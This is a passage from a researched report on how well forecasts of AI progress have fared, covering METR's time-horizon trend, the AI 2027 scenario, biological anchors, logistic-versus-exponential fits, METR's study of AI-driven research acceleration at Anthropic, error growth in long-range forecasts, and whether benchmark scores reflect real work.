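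Schrittwieser also predicted that a model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. His measure was GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which judges compare a model's work with a professional's. Leading models now match or beat the professionals in many of these comparisons, so on that measure the prediction has largely come true. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that a high score would not mean AI could do the whole job.

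Some people doubted METR's trend line from the start. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the line had few data points and combined two kinds of system. The writer argued that ordinary language models had stopped improving at tasks of a few minutes, and that reasoning models accounted for the rest of the rise. He thought progress had been slowing for a couple of years. Asked what would change his mind, he named new insights from language models and METR's results holding up. In 2026 he added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!" but didn't specify what he was wrong about. His median forecast for human-level AI, somewhere between mid-2030 and 2040, can't be judged yet, and one year of results that fit METR's trend can't refute it.

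Another LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, accepted the faster pace but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward took up a large share of computing budgets. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes in stages how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027 and includes numbers that readers can check. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario does not extend METR's trend line, because its writers had nearly finished when METR published and they expected growth faster than exponential as AI sped up AI research.

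AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, so twelve real months covered just under eight months of the scenario. The group got this figure by averaging within each category of prediction first. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

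The scenario's largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

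The group also marked the scenario down for overestimating how much AI speeds up AI research. It did so mainly because it had lowered its own estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, after a randomised trial by METR found that programmers took longer with AI tools than without. The speed-up grew during 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since conceded this grade is arguably too harsh.

By November 2026, people disagreed about whether the scenario was still too fast. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz considers reality several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR's range for that estimate was 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the acceleration due to the use of AI. But the speed of model improvement and the speed of research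 need not rise together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Forecasts by judgement

In 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly fast progress. According to his *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, a Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, another of the benchmarks, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

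The Forecasting Research Institute found errors in the same direction in its 2022 tournament. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. In 2026 the institute judged that the median expert on a newer panel was again substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

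A group much more optimistic about AI did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. A few dozen explained their reasoning, which shows how some errors arose. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the forecast was 20 points too low, partly because people judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that scores rise fast in the middle of an S-curve and guessed close to 90%, but the best score was 81%. A few forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, exceeded its theoretical maximum.

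The forecasters extended a trend but still underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting value in the survey, but many forecasters also assumed too little growth. They expected revenue to double or triple each year, and even tripling the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

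Forecasters who choose their own questions are harder to compare. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. This 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* has a strong reputation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. However, Alexander worked on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, and people remember this essay out of many partly because it did well.

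### The biological-anchors model

The most elaborate long-range forecast is the one Cotra made in 2020, when she worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. She asked when AI would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model estimates how much computing it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the amount of computation in a human brain. These comparisons are the anchors. It then projects how much effective computing a developer could afford in year *t*:

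*A*(*t*) = money spent × computations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The forecast is the year in which *A*(*t*) reaches the requirement. Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Those dates are still ahead, so reviewers can score only the model's inputs. Alexander did so in a review quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found the projections of spending and of computations per dollar close to what happened, which he considered impressive. But the model assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real gain was about 200%, or a tripling. A few smaller errors were in the same direction.

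An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast. Suppose that spending and cheaper chips together double affordable computing every year, and that the goal requires 100 million times the effective computing of 2020. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, effective computing grows 2.6-fold a year and reaches the goal in 2039. If their efficiency triples each year, it grows sixfold a year and reaches the goal in 2030.

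Cotra had based the 30% mainly on one study, which measured how the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell over the years. Later research found that the measured speed of progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the gains, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, unlike improving on the best models. Cotra had rounded her estimate down and described it as the input she was least sure of.

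Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether this was an honest mistake in one number. One suggested that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The reply was that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that even rounding its result up would have given a date far too late. The critic answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in the first place. Neither side can prove its case, but the exchange shows that trend forecasts still depend on judgement where data are thin.

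### Which way the errors ran

| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020: yearly gain in algorithms | Trend from one study | 30% | about 200% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021: MATH, June 2022 | Judgement | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021: MMLU, June 2022 | Judgement | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: Olympiad gold | Judgement | 2030 or 2035 | 2025 | Too slow |
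| Survey in Epoch AI: Cybench, end of 2025 | Mixed | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Same survey: OSWorld (computer use) | Mixed | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Same survey: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Mixed | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Same survey: RE-Bench | Mixed | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Same survey: SWE-bench Verified | Mixed | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| METR's long trend, March 2025: horizon in February 2026 | Trend, 7 months | 3 hours | about 12 hours | Too slow |
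| METR's recent trend, March 2025: same horizon | Trend, 4 months | 7 hours | about 12 hours | Low, but within the interval |
| AI 2027, April 2025: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Scenario | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025: eight-hour horizon | Trend | mid-2026 | February 2026 | Slightly too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026: horizon at end of 2026 | Trend and judgement | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | Too slow so far |

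These forecasts use different units, but one can compare some of them by dividing the predicted time to reach a result by the actual time. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted almost four years for a score that took ten months, so progress ran at more than four times their pace. For Olympiad gold, the ratio is nearly three for the experts and over four for the superforecasters. On METR's long trend, the time horizon would take 25 months to grow from one hour to 12 hours. It took a little over 11 months, so the ratio is 2.2, compared with 1.3 for the four-month trend.

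By this measure, the trend lines did better than the forecasters who relied on judgement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because METR had six years of data to fit, while MATH was new and had hardly any past scores to extend. The 2025 survey also shows that people who follow AI closely can predict well a year ahead without a formal model.

Forecasters also can't correct for the usual error just by speeding up every prediction. A correction based on MATH would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified worse. The survey's forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the forecasts that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It finds AI revenue well behind his projection, whereas the 2025 survey's forecasters greatly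 underestimated revenue.

### What a good year reveals about the next ten or twenty

The successes of 2025 and 2026 amount to only a few independent tests. METR's trend line, Schrittwieser's prediction and Cotra's forecast all concern the same measure over overlapping months, and the same improvement in training helped raise scores on several benchmarks. If that improvement had come two years later, most of these forecasts would have overestimated the pace of progress together.

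Accuracy over one year is also a weak guide to a person's long-range views. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them later. Some people may give a later date because they doubt what benchmarks measure rather than because they expect slower gains.

The biological-anchors model shows how a small yearly error compounds. A yearly gain of 30% and a yearly tripling differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year, which a forecaster could attribute to noise. They differ by a factor of 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

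Defenders of trend forecasts in an Astral Codex Ten discussion pointed to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), American economic output and the spread of solar panels, all of which followed their trends for decades. These trends are well known partly because they lasted, so typical trends don't last as long as these examples suggest. A critic in the same discussion agreed that ten years might be more likely than 15 if the current approach works, but thought a basic flaw in it could add decades.

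A simple calculation shows how slowly a good record should raise confidence in a long forecast. Suppose that a lasting slowdown has the same unknown chance of starting in every year, and that at the outset every value of that chance is equally plausible. After *n* years without a slowdown, the probability of another *m* years without one is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

METR's record covers about seven years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026. Under the assumption of equal chances, that gives the trend an 89% chance of continuing for one more year, 44% for ten and 29% for twenty. If it continues for another year, the chance that it lasts ten years beyond that rises only from 44% to 47%. The assumption is crude, and someone who knew what was driving the trend, and how long the money, chips and data behind it could keep growing, could replace it with a better one.

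## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

A trend line can fit seven years of data closely and still give a poor forecast for the next ten. Growth may be about to level off, and past data often can't show this. The money, computing power and research effort behind the growth may start to increase more slowly or more quickly than before. Even if none of this happens, small departures from the trend add up over the years.

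### Exponential and logistic growth

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, starts in the same way and then bends towards a ceiling. Epidemics are the textbook case: infections multiply while almost everyone can still catch the disease, and slow down as the uninfected run out. Let *L* be the ceiling, *t*<sub>0</sub> the midpoint (the date on which the logistic curve reaches half of *L*) and *k* the early growth rate. Then

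exponential = *L* × *e*<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

logistic = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>. Long before the midpoint this ratio is barely above 1, so the two curves are almost the same. The table measures time in doublings of the exponential.

| Date | Exponential divided by logistic | Logistic curve as a share of its ceiling |
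|---|---|---|
| Four doublings before the midpoint | 1.06 | 6% |
| Two doublings before | 1.25 | 20% |
| Midpoint | 2 | 50% |
| Two doublings after | 5 | 80% |
| Four doublings after | 17 | 94% |

At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the exponential and logistic curves differ by only 25% fourteen months before the logistic curve's midpoint. Time-horizon estimates are too uncertain to show a gap that small. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the bottom, so even the factor-of-two gap at the midpoint would fit inside it. Data from the early part of a logistic curve therefore contain almost no information about how high its ceiling is.

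### A forecast that METR's trend would bend

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the bend might already have come. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, the latest being OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, steepness and midpoint to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The best fit had its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but had found a midpoint far in the future.

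The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased towards the logistic. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors on an ordinary scale, where 20% is 24 minutes for a two-hour horizon but less than half a second for GPT-2's two-second one, so their comparison depends almost entirely on recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves minimise different errors. They tested their curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

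They also fitted a model with two components:

horizon = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without training in step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. The two *γ*s are constants, and each component follows its own logistic curve. The estimated midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then levels off. METR's straight line could therefore reflect a series of separate inventions, each producing rapid gains as progress from the previous one slowed. It would stay straight only if the next invention arrived before the latest one levelled off.

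Epoch AI also linked the change of pace to reasoning models. On three of its four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. So two teams can agree that a change of method made the trend steeper but disagree about whether progress will then level off.

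Later models exceeded the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the fitted midpoint, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been close to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and even the lower bound of its interval was 5 hours. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months, also shows no slowdown after June 2026, although a few months is a short time to detect one.

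A stricter measure gave some support to the bending curve. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of it were. Their date was wrong, but their general point that data alone can't rule out a plateau still holds.

People who infer a sudden speed-up from a few data points run the same risk. *Over eight months of progress in two* took the jump in ECI score from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, two months apart, and converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. From a starting point of 12 hours, those doublings gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later with a reported horizon of about one work week, less than half as long.

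### Birth rates, solar power and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander replied to the Wharton paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to flatten now. He writes that United Nations demographers have repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The yearly World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that solar installation would level off, but it kept growing. He lists the Wharton curve first among these premature predictions of leveling off.

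The examples show that experts can make this mistake for years in a row, but not how common the mistake is, because Alexander picked cases in which the forecasters were wrong. A fair test would start with a set of growing trends, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many flattened within ten years. The airspeed record, which his own essay includes, did flatten. It rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

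For people who don't know what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule also used on his blog to estimate the wait for a new method. Counting from 2019, he gets a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. The same rule gives a 41% chance that it lasts ten more years, close to the 44% from the equal-chances calculation for METR's record.

How far a trend can be extended depends heavily on when it began. Alexander's rule is based on the number of years since the trend last changed shape, and METR's trend grew steeper in 2024.

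| Start of the present trend | Years so far | Chance of 10 more years | Chance of 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 47% | 31% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 41% | 26% |
| 2024, the latest change of pace | about 2.5 | 20% | 11% |

The last row best fits the rule as Alexander states it, and it makes another decade at the present pace unlikely. But a trend can also speed up, as this one did in 2024, so 20% is not the chance that AI keeps improving quickly. Alexander treats the rule as a last resort and would rather people modelled what produces the trend. For airspeed, he thinks an engineer could have worked out how fast a ramjet can go, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for a successor.

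### What keeps the curve rising

Developers get a better AI model by using more computing power to train it or by using that power more efficiently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies the amount of computing power by the efficiency of its use to get "effective compute", much as her biological-anchors model did in 2020. An improvement in algorithms or design counts as a compute multiplier. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a third of the computing power, its multiplier is three. To find multipliers, researchers need ideas, people or AI systems to implement them, and more computing power to test them. Models also need data, which developers increasingly produce themselves because the supply of existing text is limited.

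Money pays for the chips and the researchers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The rate rose partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total. More revenue buys more computing power, which helps produce better models and more revenue.

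This cycle can't run at its present speed for ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. If that revenue grew eightfold every year, it would pass the output of the world economy, roughly $115 trillion, by the end of 2029. Even if it tripled every year, it would pass that level in 2033. Investors can pay for computing power before the revenue arrives, but they face the same limit a little later.

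A slowdown in spending need not end the trend in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training compute grows fourfold a year and compute multipliers grow threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold and doubles every 3.3 months. If spending then stops growing, and cheaper chips alone raise training compute by 40% a year, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year and doubles every 5.8 months, which is markedly slower but far from a plateau. This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as before, although researchers would have less new computing power for experiments.

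As researchers use up the easier ideas, which Cotra calls the low-hanging fruit, each further multiplier takes more work to find. In the past, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying chips. But they can't expand the number of able researchers tenfold every few years, so how long the trend continues depends on whether AI systems can do more of the research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

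METR tried to measure this from inside a leading company, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers examined scores of released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing figures and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

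The main public result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests.

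Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but in a different way. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and he argues that such a run usually produces a one-off jump, which forecasters shouldn't mistake for a faster trend. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and AI risk, calls this a fair point about the scores. It also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had let METR publish.

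The contract let Anthropic remove anything confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other developers. A company could have good grounds for doing this, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for a forecast.

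METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The public evidence for the 80% figure is thin. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these polls very little weight because employees had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains do not necessarily speed up a company by the same amount.

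Cotra works for METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the removed material. She worked out how much faster the researchers would have to be. If compute multipliers used to supply half the growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast as before to double that growth while training compute grows at its old rate. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. But finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power requires 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times. She notes that this agrees well with the employees' answer of 12, but the agreement is weak support because METR distrusts that answer and her own range began at four.

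Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He is an economist who had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to find fault with it, and had come away convinced that the acceleration was real. His objection concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the training runs METR had examined as a possible cause. If AI lets researchers write up and code many more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

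software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With R&D compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour. If labour and compute grow together, each only has to double, and compute supplies 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Multiplying the remaining 55% by METR's 80% gives a similar rough estimate of 44%. He adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

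Tadepalli and METR may partly be crediting the same gain to different causes, because on Tadepalli's account AI made the extra experiments worth buying. The difference still matters for a long forecast, because copies of an AI researcher are cheap once the model exists, while spending on chips, buildings and electricity can't keep growing at its past rate for much longer. The larger the share of the gain due to R&D compute, the sooner the acceleration runs into that limit.

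METR foresaw no serious shortage of algorithms, computing power or data, but it looked only 12 months ahead. Its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its final assessment. By relying on easily checked tasks, METR may even understate progress in one respect. According to 80,000 Hours, METR points out that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

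If better models speed up the work on their successors, the trend could bend upwards again. According to 80,000 Hours, two years of progress at the old pace now take one year, and might later take six months, then three months, then six weeks. If every block took half as long as the last, infinitely many of them would fit into two years. So this pattern has to break as well, and nobody yet knows whether it would break after one more halving or after ten.

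### How errors accumulate

Even if nothing about the trend changes, progress varies from year to year. METR's straight-line fit treats every model's distance from the line as separate, so an unusually good year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, propose a model in which such deviations last. It is called a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of the quantity, for example the price of a solar panel. Each year,

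*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. A good year raises the starting point for all the years after it. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds *τ* times the average change over the past *m* years. The variance of the error is then

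*K*<sup>2</sup> × (*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

The term *τ* comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, which no amount of past data can remove. The term *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m* comes from having estimated the drift from only *m* yearly changes, and a small mistake in the drift repeats itself every year. This second source overtakes the first when *τ* is greater than *m*. (If the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few years, the variance rises by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is the same for every distance ahead.)

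METR's original trend ran from 2019 to 2025, so it contains six yearly changes (*m* = 6). The typical error is then 3.2 times as large at ten years as at two, and 5.7 times as large at 20 years as at two. With 20 yearly changes instead of six, the error at ten years would be a quarter smaller.

We need a value for *K* to turn this into hours and dates. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also improve unevenly. On their fitted line, *K* is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in natural logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is an improvement of 1.19 a year, which gives a *K* of 0.92. That rate is faster than any in their data, where the fastest improver, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year and had a *K* of 0.83. But METR's series has also been very uneven. The leading horizon grew 1.8-fold in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and almost sevenfold in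 the next nine months.

| Years ahead | *τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/6 | Typical error in the horizon | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | a factor of 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 26.7 | a factor of about 120 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 86.7 | a factor of about 5,400 | 7.2 |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would be further off. The seven-month trend gives 1,200 work-years after ten years, but an error of one standard deviation could make that as low as 10 or as high as 140,000. The timing errors in the last column are less discouraging. A level that the trend reaches in 2036 might typically arrive four years earlier or later, which is a usable forecast for many purposes, provided that the level is meaningful.

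Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They took the prices or costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household goods, and based each forecast on the five latest yearly changes. The data allowed 6,391 such forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, much as the theory predicts. They were somewhat larger than the simple formula gives, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

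A forecaster of AI should expect worse results than this record shows, for three reasons. First, the researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, but a forecaster at the outset could not have known to leave it out. Second, the records track the cost of products that stay roughly the same, such as a watt of solar capacity, which fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, whereas a task that takes a month differs from one that takes an hour in more than length. Third, most of the 53 remaining technologies improved by less than 15% a year, so even a large proportional mistake in the rate caused only a limited error in the forecast over a decade.

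Forecasters can try to do better by relating progress to an input instead of to the date. Experience curves, for example, relate prices to the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests these curves with the same hindcasting method, but assumes that the forecaster knows future production in advance. Someone predicting AI ability in 2040 from computing power would similarly have to guess how much computing power companies will have bought by then.

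### The record of long-range technology forecasts

Few researchers have checked technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews the handful of studies that exist. The least encouraging is by Fye and colleagues (2013), who looked at forecasts that gave a year for some technical event. About 38% of those up to ten years ahead came true on time, compared with 14% of those further ahead, even though the longer forecasts had a wider margin for error. A forecast counted as on time if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, which allowed six years for a 20-year forecast and 18 months for a five-year one.

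Kott and Perconti's own results are much better. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, taken from reports, a magazine article, a book and a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each had come true, and the overall accuracy was "quite high". However, the rules were generous. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any advanced country had a tested prototype by 2020, and the scientists could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to assess, and they published the study two years before the target date.

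The difference between 14% and "quite high" probably has more to do with the questions than with the forecasters. Fye and colleagues required the right date, whereas Kott and Perconti asked only whether something existed by a given date. Accuracy also varies by field. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti likewise found a large difference between information technology and technology meant to have physical effects. This is encouraging for AI forecasters because AI belongs mostly with computers, but forecasts about robots and other systems that act on the physical world may be less accurate.

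Forecasts of AI come in both forms. "Some AI system will complete a month-long software task by 2036" is the kind of forecast Kott and Perconti scored. METR's central estimate of mid-2029 for the same achievement is the kind Fye and colleagues scored. METR made that estimate a little over four years ahead, so it will count as correct under their rule if the event happens between spring 2028 and autumn 2030.

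## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

AI agents do much worse on real work for companies than their benchmark results suggest. How much this matters for a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If the tasks agents can do at work are always a tenth as long as the ones they can do on a benchmark, every date in the forecast should be a year or two later. If the gap keeps growing, a benchmark trend is a poor guide to how well agents will do real work at any date.

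### Why a high score can mislead

People would take too long to mark thousands of attempts, so benchmark designers choose clearly defined, self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Lee contrasts these with ordinary jobs, in which one task depends on others, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A score can therefore be accurate for the tasks in the benchmark and still overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

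Sometimes the score is wrong even for those tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers fixed in public software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which a computer then tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

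That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every bug correctly might score only 84%. Two of the best-known overestimates of AI progress were forecasts above 84% for this benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted 85% for mid-2025, and the forecast in Epoch AI's survey was 88% for the end of 2025. Faulty tests may explain part of those misses. Leakage raises scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a test that rejects every other correct fix. A rising score near the top of the scale could therefore come from memorization as easily as from better programming.

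A repair can also pass sound tests but be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions.

Time horizons are usually reported for 50% success, which raises a further problem. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it. METR's logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much the success rate matters. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is five times shorter, as was typical in METR's 2025 results, then its 80% horizon is only about 3.2 hours.

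| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

The last two rows come from the formula alone. As Marcus points out, there are no measured trends for 95% or 99%.

A 50% success rate can still be valuable if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. At that rate, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But an agent's attempts at the same task are often far from independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so repeating those would not have helped. A low success rate would also be enough for some goals. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would matter much less.

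### Criticism of METR's tasks

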